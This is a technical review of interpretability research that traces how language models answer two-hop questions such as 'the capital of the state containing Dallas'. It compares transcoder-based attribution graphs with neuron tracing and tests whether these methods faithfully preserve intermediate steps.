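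The interventions also check the details only coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues point out that they usually change whole groups of features and look only at whether the effects go in the expected direction. In a broader test, they made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The original model produced the output of the Dallas swap, so that result doesn't depend on the replacement model being accurate, but the exact chain from Texas through "say Austin" to the logit is less certain.

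*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a 2025 paper, covers the same three examples, along with a prompt about opposites and one about anatomy, and reports a similar division by depth. Features that carried over when the researchers changed the entity were at layer 6.3 on average, while the "say X" features were at layer 16.4. This supports the general order of the steps, but four families of prompts are too few to show how common an intermediate step like Texas is. That requires larger sets, such as the 50 and 100 prompts that researchers have since traced.

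## Repeating the trace across many prompts and in raw neurons

Grouping the features of one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, which limits how many prompts can be studied. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group the features and traced 100 questions about capitals. Other researchers have tried different types of question, or traced a model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. These results give a better idea of whether the Dallas graph was typical.

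### One hundred questions about capitals

Patel and colleagues used PLTs and Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Every prompt had the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Fifty prompts had a US state as the bridge entity, one for each state, and fifty had a country, such as Canada for a question about Toronto. They pruned each graph to about 45 features, far fewer than usual, so only the most influential features remained.

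OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did the annotation. It described each feature using five text samples that activated the feature and the tokens the feature promoted or suppressed. It then sorted the descriptions into named groups, and finally merged duplicates and dropped irrelevant groups. The annotation cost about 5 cents per graph.

GPT-5 mini produced a group for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the researchers found a suitable feature that GPT-5 mini had left ungrouped. The last graph contained no such feature after pruning.

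Some of the 97 are weaker evidence than others. For a question about Cancun, the bridge entity is Mexico and the answer is Mexico City, so a "Mexico" group could represent the first word of the answer instead of the country. GPT-5 mini also received each question and the model's three most likely answers, so it could presumably have inferred the bridge entity, such as Texas for Dallas, from the question alone. It was instructed to take group names from the feature descriptions and not from the prompt, but hiding the question would have been a stricter test.

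The researchers then used constrained patching to check whether the model relied on these groups. Switching a bridge group off lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling the group's activation raised it. They plot the effect for each prompt but don't report an average.

The effects were in the same direction on questions that Gemma had originally answered wrongly. The features for the state or country could apparently still promote the right capital, but too weakly to make it the top answer. This fits the earlier finding that a model can retrieve the right bridge entity and still get the question wrong, and it means that a bridge group in the graph doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

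### How good are automatic groups?

Patel and colleagues compared their method with human annotation on 15 graphs that researchers had already grouped by hand. In one test, a language model acting as judge read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. The judge was right 81% of the time for groups that GPT-5 mini made from the 50 most influential features, 67% for human groups and 22% for random groups. This test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini had sorted the features by those same descriptions. In a fairer test, the judge had to pick the five text samples out of ten that activated a group's features. Automatic and human groups both scored about 82%.

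A group can pass both tests without explaining how the model reaches its answer. When the researchers ran their method on about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups were named after a step in the calculation, and most were named after digits in the prompt. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% and 70% on the two tests. Capitals are an easy case for this method because the missing step is a named place, which can appear in the description of a single feature.

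### Swapping the bridge entity in four kinds of question

A drop in the right answer's probability after suppressing a group of features is weak evidence that the group's label is correct. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to replace one US state with another inside Gemma 2 2B, using either labelled features or random ones from the same layers. The original capital disappeared from the output in 93% of cases with the labelled features and 83% with the random ones. Getting the model to name a particular new capital was much harder, and almost never worked with random features.

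This paper is a much expanded revision of the 2025 work on probe prompting mentioned earlier. Birardi and Paulo used a CLT with about 2.5 million features and grouped them by their behaviour on a few related sentences. For the Dallas question, these included sentences about Texas, its capital and what a capital is. One feature at layer 20 was most active on "is" in the original prompt, so it looked like a detector for that word. In the other sentences it was also active on "the" and "as", but always shortly before the word "capital", so they labelled it "say capital".

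They sorted features into three sets, for the starting entity, the bridge entity and the answer. To swap one entity for another, they multiplied the original entity's features by −2 and the new entity's by 20, then let the model continue the text. In one prompt about Fort Wayne, Indiana, swapping the state to Minnesota changed the answer from Indianapolis to the start of "St. Paul".

They also left attention free to respond, which makes a successful swap more convincing than one under constrained patching.

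The table shows how often the model named the new answer. The first three columns of results come from swapping a single set of features at a fixed strength of 20. The "best" column uses the most successful combination of sets for each pair, with the strength adjusted if the swap failed at 20.

| Chain | Pairs | Start only | Bridge only | Answer only | Best | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
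| City, state, capital | 2,450 | 8.3% | 24.1% | 19.8% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Character, book, author | 90 | 8.9% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Product, company, founder | 132 | 0.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painting, painter, first name | 90 | 3.3% | 1.1% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The "best" figures overstate how reliable a swap is. With all three sets and a strength of 20, the success rate for US states was only 31%. The comparison with random features is reasonable, because Birardi and Paulo gave those features several attempts and the same search over strengths. But many of the best combinations include features for the new answer, which can promote that answer directly without a second lookup.

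The "bridge only" column is therefore the most relevant to two-hop reasoning. The books give the clearest result. Replacing only the book features led the model to the new author in 63% of cases, compared with 10% for replacing only the author features. This gap is hard to explain unless the model uses the book to find the author. The evidence covers only ten characters, but it is valuable because the question has nothing to do with capitals.

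For US states, the bridge features alone worked about a quarter of the time. That is probably an underestimate, because a strength of 20 was often too high. When the researchers searched for better strengths, most of those that worked were around 2.4 or 6.9.

The "start only" column is harder to explain. If the model works from city to state to capital, replacing the city should change the capital, but it rarely did. One possible reason is that greatly amplifying early features disrupts the later layers that would normally look up the state. Another is that the original state's features, which this swap leaves alone, keep supporting the old answer.

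Some failures came from misleading labels. After a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The "Kansas" features seem to have represented Kansas cities in general. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, features labelled as representing the company made the model say "Rift", the name of an Oculus product. Both groups of features were related to the right subject but didn't function as the two-hop account describes.

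Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatic groups with human ones on only one graph, the Dallas graph on Neuronpedia. They took questions about the other 49 states and tried to change each answer to Austin. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38, but the human groups used only about four features per swap, compared with 97 for the automatic ones. Using the 100 most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels, worked for only six states. A feature's influence in a graph is therefore a poor guide to whether it can steer the answer, at least when researchers ignore what it represents.

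### Which features carry over from one question to the next

If the model has a general method for finding capitals, the graphs for questions about different states should share many features. Birardi and Paulo measured the overlap between two graphs as the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap for US states averaged 0.47, with 0.54 in the early layers and 0.29 in the late ones. This difference would fit early layers handling the common wording and late layers the specific answer.

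The average covers 1,225 pairs, exactly the number of ways to pair 50 states, so it seems to measure the overlap between states. That makes it weak evidence of whether features stay the same when the question is reworded, which is what they describe it as testing. They also report that a feature was most active on the same token in 85% to 98% of comparisons between prompt variants, which is more direct evidence of stability.

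The graphs for Dallas and Oakland, the best-known pair, overlap more than those for about 93% of state pairs, so this pair makes features seem to carry over better than they usually do.

This pair also shows a problem with the labels. The method labelled fifteen features "say Austin" in the Dallas graph but "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph, and four others changed from "Texas" to "California". Birardi and Paulo consider this appropriate, since the features play matching roles on the two prompts. But a feature that is active for both states can't by itself indicate which state is meant. Some "Texas" features may represent US states in general, or whichever state the question is about. This could also explain why suppressing the Texas group in Claude 3.5 Haiku produced scattered words instead of another state's capital.

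### Tracing neurons instead of learned features

All of this evidence depends on transcoders, which only approximate the MLPs. Neurons are part of the model, so a graph of neurons needs no extra training and has no error nodes. Most researchers have avoided using neurons because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons because researchers examined the wrong part of the MLP.

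Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, in which every entry mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons inside the MLP. The nonlinear function acts on each of these neurons separately, which favors keeping different information in different neurons.

They tested this on sentences in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, such as "The parents are". They needed about a hundredth as many units from the middle of the MLP as from its output to get the same effect on the model's choice. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons were enough. When they set all other neurons to their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Features from sparse autoencoders did about as well.

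This scoring method is RelP, short for relevance patching. It gives each neuron a score equal to its activation multiplied by a gradient:

RelP(v) = v × ∂M/∂v

Here v is the neuron's activation and M is the output to explain. In the capitals experiment, M is the sum of the five highest logits. The gradient ∂M/∂v measures how much M changes for a small change in v. RelP computes this gradient in a simplified version of the model with frozen attention patterns and normalization factors, as in an attribution graph.

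The MLPs need more care. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Arora and colleagues studied, each neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input:

v = g × σ(g) × u

The numbers g and u are different weighted sums of the input, and σ(g) is a value between 0 and 1 that acts as a gate. RelP freezes the gate at its recorded value, which leaves the product of g and u.

This product would normally cause double counting. Suppose the gate is 0.5, g is 2 and u is 3, so the neuron's activation is 3. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2 × (0.5 × 3) = 3 for g and 3 × (0.5 × 2) = 3 for u, a total of 6 for an activation of 3. RelP therefore halves both gradients, so each input gets 1.5 and the total is 3. Without this "half rule", the score would double at every MLP along a path, and the score for a path through five MLPs would be 32 times too large.

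RelP needs one backward pass through the model. Integrated gradients, the method Arora and colleagues compared it with, needed ten in their set-up because it averages gradients at several activation strengths. RelP is faster, but it treats the gates as fixed, so it can show what passed through an open gate but only part of why the gate was open.

### The Dallas circuit in Llama

Arora and colleagues applied RelP to 50 questions about state capitals, reworded for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the total to be explained. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, picked out 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

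The groups for "capital" and "state" have six neurons each, "say a capital" has four, "say Austin" has three, and "Dallas" and "Texas" have two each. Some neurons fit their labels only loosely. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

The match with Haiku is partly expected, because the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and set aside 91% of the neurons. The interventions are better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, and for five of the six groups this changed the top answer in the way the group's label suggests. When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, Llama named the capitals of other states, a cleaner result than the scattered words Haiku produced.

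The exception was the "state" group, which didn't change the top answer. The state features mattered little in Haiku too, probably because "Dallas" and "capital" provide most of the information needed for the answer. The word "state" helps distinguish Austin from Washington, but "Dallas" already points to Texas.

Arora and colleagues then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions. This neuron, in layer 23, responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. They varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value. On most questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

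A single neuron out of several hundred thousand can do this, and the same one worked on most of the set, so the experiment avoids the problem of choosing neurons to suit each question. It shows that Llama usually has the name of the state available when it answers, but not that Llama used the state to find the capital. The model could work out the state and still get the capital through a shortcut.

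### Grouping neurons automatically

The weakest part of the Llama study is that its 23 neurons were chosen by hand. *ADAG*, a follow-up by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), automated the whole process. For each neuron, it calculated how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. An algorithm grouped neurons that were similar in both respects across the 50 questions, and language models described the groups.

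They checked the descriptions by asking another language model to predict a group's behaviour from its description alone. On the hand-made groups for Dallas, human and automatic descriptions of what activates a group did equally well, with an average correlation of about 0.78 between predicted and actual values. Automatic descriptions of a group's effect on the answer did better than human ones, at 0.81 compared with 0.65.

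The researchers divided the neurons into 64 groups and switched off one at a time. Most groups had little effect on the Dallas question by themselves. These three are the ones that Arora and colleagues single out:

| Group switched off | Top answer | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin, 96.5% | |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% | |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin, 52.7% | Oklahoma rises to 22.1% |
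| "Not southern capitals" | Austin, 98.4% | |

The first of these repeats the most consistent result so far, that the model names the state when it loses the request for a capital. The same result appeared in Haiku and in the single-neuron test, and this time no human chose the neurons.

But the automatic method did not separate Dallas from Texas in the group with that name. Neurons for Dallas and neurons for Texas both get most of their input from the token "Dallas" and promote "Austin", so the algorithm has little basis for separating them. We can't use a group that combines the starting entity with the bridge entity to determine whether one leads to the other.

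Switching this group off also left "Austin" as the most likely answer. The remaining support for "Austin" must have come from other neurons or from attention, and some of it may come from a shortcut. Switching neurons off is a milder test than the earlier reversals, so it better shows how much the model normally depends on a group.

Patel and colleagues compared neurons with transcoder features more directly by using the ADAG software to trace neurons in Gemma 2 2B on their 100 capital questions. They had GPT-5 mini group the neurons as before. The model assigned 60% of the transcoder features to groups but only 22% of the neurons. They therefore kept 150 neurons per graph, which gave about 32 grouped neurons, compared with 27 grouped features.

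Even then, the neuron graphs missed some steps. For the question about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont and the neuron graph did not. For Wilmington, Delaware, the transcoder graph had groups for nearby Philadelphia and New Jersey that the neuron graph lacked. Gemma may still use Vermont when it answers, with the information spread over many neurons, none of which has a description that mentions Vermont. Transcoders seem to make the bridge entity easier to recognise, but using neurons avoids the risk that training the transcoder created a step the model doesn't have.

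### How much the repetitions add

Researchers have found features or neurons for the unstated state in models from three companies, using CLTs, PLTs and raw neurons. A flaw in one transcoder can't explain all of these results, and the Llama study used no transcoder. The methods aren't fully independent, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Even so, the agreement makes it very likely that these models represent the state while answering, and the swaps show that changing this representation can change which capital the model names.

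There is much less evidence for other kinds of question. Patel and colleagues used one sentence pattern, and the Llama studies used 50 questions of the same kind. Of the researchers covered here, only Birardi and Paulo tried other types of chain, and their results were strong for books but weak for products and paintings. Paintings may be an unfair test, because the answer is a common first name, such as Claude, that is already part of the painter's full name.

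Questions about capitals also leave plenty of room for shortcuts, because many documents mention Manchester together with London, or Munich together with Berlin. These sets weren't filtered against shortcuts in the way that Yang, Kassner and colleagues filtered theirs. A bridge group appears in 97 of the 100 graphs, so a bridge entity is nearly always present on such questions, but how much each answer depends on it is still unknown.

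Ordinary text is harder to survey. Patel and colleagues traced 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting each graph was, read the top ten themselves, and presented two. In one, the sentence described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained features for rivers, though the sentence hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote about the Flathead River. Here too, an unstated concept seems to shape the next word, but two hand-picked cases can't show how common such steps are.

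The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B came out in 2024. Arora and colleagues repeated their ADAG analyses on Qwen3 32B, which is larger but still far from the frontier. None of these studies includes Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra, which did much better on the multi-hop tests described earlier. Those models may join facts in the same way but more reliably, or they may use other methods for longer chains.

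Neuron tracing could narrow this gap for open models, because it needs only the model's weights and enough computing power. DeepSeek and Kimi would be good candidates. Detkov and colleagues have already recorded which two-hop chains these models get right and which they get wrong despite having learned both facts. Tracing both sets would show whether the bridge entity is missing in the failures, or is present but does not lead to the correct answer.

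## Checks against known circuits: do the graphs keep the intermediate step?

When a graph contains no bridge entity, either the model didn't use one or the transcoder failed to capture it. To tell which, researchers need to know the replacement model's mechanistic faithfulness, or how closely its steps match the original model's. The clearest check is to trace a network whose steps they already know.

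### How a perfect reconstruction can hide a step

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can follow different steps and still return the same list. A transcoder replaces a piece of computation, so it can produce the right output by the wrong method. An SAE is less exposed to this problem because it only describes what a vector contains. Olah thinks that having to match the original after every layer limits how far a transcoder can diverge. But a CLT has more freedom than a PLT, since a feature at the first layer can supply part of the output of every later layer.

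Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, used this freedom to show how a CLT can lose a step. They built a small network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is either 1 (true) or −1 (false), and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer computes four numbers:

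e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If they are the other way round, f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The numbers g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

When both XORs are true, the four numbers add up to 2 and i is 1. When only one is true, they add up to 1 and i is 0, so the second step depends only on the results of the first.

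Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features, and never activated a feature at the second layer. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole formula true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the values that didn't apply.

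A feature can recognise one combination by computing a − b + c − d. This sum is 4 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and at most 2 for any other input, so a threshold of 3 picks out that combination alone. But no single feature can recognise all four combinations. Ameisen and colleagues explain a similar limit for addition. A feature responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so one that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The same limit applies to XOR, and the CLT avoided it by becoming a lookup table.

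The lookup table wrongly predicts the effect of intervening on the network. Removing e, f, g and h from the residual stream before the second layer reads it makes the original network output 0 for every input. The CLT's version would still output 1 for the four true combinations, because its answer comes straight from the first layer's features. A PLT trained on the same network kept both steps, and its second-layer features read only from e, f, g and h.

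### Why extra decoders cost so little

Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the sparsity penalty, which penalizes each active feature according to the combined length of its decoder vectors. Suppose the penalty constants c and λ are both 1 and features write each value at strength 1. When inputs a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, a CLT that kept both steps would need three features, for e, g and i, with a total penalty of 3 × tanh(1), or about 2.28. A single lookup feature that writes all three values has a decoder length of √3 and a penalty of tanh(√3), or about 0.94. If that feature already writes e and g, adding i increases the penalty by only 0.05, compared with 0.76 for a separate i feature. Some transcoders instead use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and doesn't penalize the extra decoder vector.

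This arithmetic covers only one input. On the twelve inputs that make the formula false, the CLT activated two or three features, and its average over all inputs was about two, the same as for the PLT. The toy network proves that a CLT can skip a step, but it provides little evidence of how much this reduces the number of active features. Memorising every input is also unusually easy when there are only 16. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be impractical for the much larger range of inputs a language model handles.

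However, a CLT could omit the Texas step even without a lookup table. As noted for the Dallas graph, a single Dallas feature could write Texas information to later layers, and the graph would then show a shortcut that doesn't exist in the model.

However, a CLT feature writes only at its own token position, and attention still has to carry the signal from "Dallas" to "is", so a single feature can't absorb both steps of the chain when they happen at different positions. The toy network has no attention, so it can't show how much this helps.

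Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the decoder vectors for each layer separately and adding up their lengths, which would increase the penalty for extra vectors. They hadn't tried this, but one reader who had tried it on Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers. The tanh function may be part of the reason. In the example above, the change would raise the penalty for adding i from about 0.05 to 0.10, still only an eighth of the penalty for a separate feature, because tanh has nearly levelled off by then.

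Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. A feature could still skip steps within that range, but it could not jump from the start of the model to the end. In an 80-layer model, a five-layer limit would also reduce the number of decoder sets from 3,240 to about 400. The open training library from Draye and colleagues uses the combined length, as Ameisen and colleagues did.

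### Signs of step-skipping in real models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model well enough to repeat the toy experiment on one. Lange and colleagues instead looked for side effects. If early features take over the function of later ones, a CLT should have more active features in its early layers than a PLT does.

They trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers at every layer. They trained the PLTs jointly with a single summed loss, so the difference doesn't come from training the layers separately.

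Step-skipping would lower the count of active features, but so should a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that works as intended. If the model repeats a signal over ten layers, the CLT is supposed to represent it once, at the first of those layers. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the CLT merged a repeated signal or lost a step.

The pattern also looks different in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. They allowed 360 active features per token, and the split among layers was learned during training. An even split would give each layer 10. The largest share, 14.4, went to layer 16, in the middle of the model, where the MLP outputs are hardest to reconstruct. Layer 3 got 13.8, far more than expected from its low reconstruction error, and the last layer got 0.9.

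Zhuo and colleagues attribute the surplus in the early layers to the lightly penalized decoders that Lange and colleagues described. The same explanation fits the last layers, where features from earlier layers contribute much of the output. But the peak in the middle layers counts against the idea that a CLT moves most of its computation to the first layers. A second CLT in the study, which used JumpReLU and penalized only the number of active features, peaked at the same layer. Extra decoder vectors added nothing to that penalty, so if lightly penalized decoders were enough to move everything into the first layer, that should have happened in this CLT.

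Lange and colleagues measured how much of the support for Gemma 2 2B's top answer came from features at each layer. They compared an existing CLT with the Gemma Scope PLTs on a mixture of memorised passages, prompts they had written and ordinary sentences from the internet. (Their text gives 60 prompts, but a caption gives 45.) Support built up steadily from layer to layer with the PLTs, whereas nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 with the CLT.

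This striking difference comes partly from how the method assigns contributions to layers. It assigns a feature's whole contribution to the layer where the feature reads, even if most of its effect comes from writing to layer 20. A fairer comparison would assign each contribution to the layer where it enters the residual stream. The CLT and the PLTs also came from different groups, so architecture may not be the only relevant difference between them.

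### The software licence

The most specific evidence comes from a single sentence in the MIT License, which accompanies a great deal of free software. Gemma 2 2B has memorised its phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" and predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce "sell". One promotes any form of the word, including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "build" or "bake". According to this graph, the model combines general knowledge of grammar with what it has memorised about the licence. In the CLT graph, the researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list group. The features that promote "sell" connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or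 are active almost everywhere, which looks like simple recall of a memorised text.

The researchers also tested the verb-list features outside the licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. When the researchers set these features to −0.7 times their normal value, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change had a similar effect on a licence they had made up, so the features do more than help recite one memorised text.

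This is good evidence that Gemma has a signal for verb form that the CLT doesn't represent separately, but weaker evidence about how Gemma completes the licence. The features missed nearly half of the new verb lists, and a signal that can change the verb form when reversed might still contribute little to the normal prediction. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right here and that the PLT graph could contain an intermediate step Gemma doesn't use.

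Readers raised similar doubts. One found the licence example unconvincing because it might only mean that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that missing features in the middle layers were exactly the problem, that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss them, and that more case studies were under way. The same reader asked whether the number of layers in the toy CLT mattered, given that a one-layer network can compute the formula. Lange answered that it does, because a CLT is meant to reveal how the original model solved the task, and that model used two steps.

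Another reader wanted to see the toy CLT give wrong answers on inputs outside its training data, such as values between −1 and 1. This reader thought a wrong account of the steps matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. Lange liked the test but thought it too weak to define faithfulness, because two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly while one uses repeated addition and the other the method taught at school. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since interventions can distinguish mechanisms that agree on every input. Altering an intermediate result would make the two programs behave differently, as it does with the toy network and its CLT.

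### Anthropic's own measurements

Ameisen and colleagues had already described the risk that a CLT could merge steps that are separate in the original model. On the capital-city analogy described earlier, the CLT graph had a shorter average path than the PLT graph (2.3 steps against 3.7) but lost the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features. Most of what it removed was probably harmless repetition, since seven Copenhagen features in a row explain no more than one. But the step from Copenhagen to Denmark isn't repetition, because it leads from a city to the place that contains it, like the step from Dallas to Texas. You can't tell from path length alone whether a graph is shorter because it lost repeated features or because it lost a step like this.

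To test how well the graphs predict what happens in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the graphs' influence scores was 0.72. A feature's influence on the answer also predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation or its direct edge to the answer did. This supports using influence scores, which count indirect paths, for pruning.

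The correlation is weaker evidence that no steps are missing. Constrained patching guarantees some of the direct effects between features, so part of the correlation is automatic. The comparison also uses absolute values, so it doesn't test whether a feature promotes or suppresses the next one. Most importantly, it covers only features that are in the graph. If a CLT has merged Texas into Dallas, there is no Texas feature to remove, and the correlation can stay high.

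The broader test mentioned earlier compares how the original model and the local replacement model respond to the same change, and can in principle detect a missing step. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both models and made three kinds of change: changing a feature, pushing the residual stream in the direction a feature reads from, and pushing it in a random direction. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared difference between them was about 0.4 of the size of the original's response.

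These two numbers are consistent. When two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their normalized squared difference is at least 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, whatever their lengths. So at one layer's distance, nearly all of the mismatch was in the direction of the response rather than its size.

The gap grew over later layers, and the size of the response eventually became very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because normalization factors are fixed in the local replacement model but can change in the original. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. Adding features improved reconstruction but evidently didn't bring the mechanism any closer to the original model's.

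On the same test, PLTs had about the same cosine similarity as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but it then built up slightly faster in the largest PLTs. This comparison is the best available evidence against a general claim that CLTs are less faithful than PLTs. But it averages over many changes, so one lost step would hardly affect it. In the toy network, changing e would immediately reveal the fault, because i would respond in the original and not in the CLT. In a language model, the researcher would have to know which direction to change.

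### A mechanism that researchers already understood

GPT-2 small offers a test on a real language model, because researchers had already partly worked out one of its behaviours by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it predicts a two-digit number greater than 11. Work published in 2023 identified MLP neurons responsible for this. Each neuron promotes years later than the one in the prompt and suppresses earlier ones.

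*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, repeats the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The researchers trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, made a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year over the century and recorded which answers each feature promoted.

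The CLT did find relevant features without being told what to look for. The researchers hand-picked the clearest ones to describe, and these five give an idea of the variety:

| Starting years for which it is active | What it promotes |
|---|---|
| nearly all | years after 12, especially after 60 |
| 6 to 14 | years from about 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | years around 11 |
| below 27 | low years, the opposite of what the task needs |
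| odd years | even years |

The first feature would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90, so it generally favors large numbers. The second and third depend on the starting year, but only within a narrow range. The last one has little to do with the task. In ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons", which suggests that it represents opposites in general. The CLT features look more like a collection of special cases than the single comparison that the neurons perform across the range.

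Goodfire cautions that it chose its features from a single prompt, while the earlier work combined many, and that using more prompts might have filtered out irrelevant features. It also measured each feature's direct effect on the answer in isolation, although the features act together. The text samples for the first feature showed it responding to the largest year in a sequence, so part of its dependence on the starting year may come from features that the measurement left out.

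Lindsey and colleagues write in their joint replication that they think the narrow features probably result from training transcoders to be sparse. They describe the same problem with addition. Other researchers have found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with operations like those in trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup features for particular pairs of digits, and no helix. A transcoder can match the model on every prompt and still break up a structure that appears only when many prompts are compared.

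This matters less for two-hop questions than step-skipping does. A set of narrow Texas features, each for a different context, would still show the model passing through Texas, and researchers can group them. Neither year comparison nor addition has an unstated named entity between two facts, so these replications can't show how often a CLT leaves one out. The same limit applies to the 2024 result from Dunefsky and colleagues, who used PLTs on the same year-comparison circuit.

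### Per-layer transcoders can also mislead

The licence example might suggest using PLTs whenever the steps matter. Olah shows that they have faults of their own, using a layer that does nothing but take the absolute value of each input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Two features per input are enough to copy this exactly, and a transcoder trained on varied data learned almost exactly those features. Olah then repeated one data point, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else, until it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature for this point alone, and the features that normally handle the first three inputs shifted so that they stayed off when the point appeared.

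The original layer processes this repeated data point the same way as any other, but the transcoder memorised it because training penalised one active feature less than three. Olah found that the tendency to memorise depended on how often the point was repeated multiplied by how strongly training rewarded sparsity, so an increase in one could make up for a decrease in the other.

The equivalent for Dallas would probably be a feature for a phrase that recurs in the training text, such as "Dallas, Texas". Such a feature could make a general lookup look like a memorised association. Inventing a bridge entity would be a different error, and Olah's experiment gives no example of a transcoder doing so. PLTs are also less able than CLTs to skip layers, because each PLT feature writes to only one layer.

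Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, which describes how each output changes when each input changes slightly. At the repeated point, the original layer's first output depends only on the first input, but the memorising feature makes the transcoder's first output depend on all three. Penalising this difference removed the extra feature, though some of the others remained slightly distorted. Computing the full Jacobian for a language model would take a great deal of computation, so Olah compared the two Jacobians' effects on random vectors instead. Olah presents this work as preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where neurons shared between concepts would blur the Jacobian.

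### What this means for the Dallas graph

A missing bridge entity is weak evidence of a shortcut, especially in a CLT graph, because the CLT may have merged the bridge entity into the starting entity. The shortcut edges that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that the joint replication found in Gemma 2 2B, may therefore be partly real and partly an effect of this merging, in unknown proportions.

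The Texas features in Haiku are harder to dismiss, because they appeared in a CLT graph despite the pressure to merge steps. Swapping them also changed the original model's answer, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats as a partly independent check on the transcoder. Arora and colleagues found Texas neurons in Llama, which supports the same conclusion.

When a graph has no bridge entity, researchers can check whether the model used one by tracing the same prompt with PLTs or neurons, or by breaking the link between the two steps in the original model. To break the link for Dallas, they would find the direction that represents Texas, for example with a probe, and remove it from the residual stream after the early layers have written it. If "Austin" then becomes much less likely while answers that don't depend on the state stay the same, the model was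 probably using Texas even though the graph left it out.

Gemma 2 2B would be a good model for measuring how often this happens, because it has both PLTs and CLTs. Using a CLT to trace the 100 capital questions from Patel and colleagues would show how many of the 97 bridge entities in their PLT graphs disappear.

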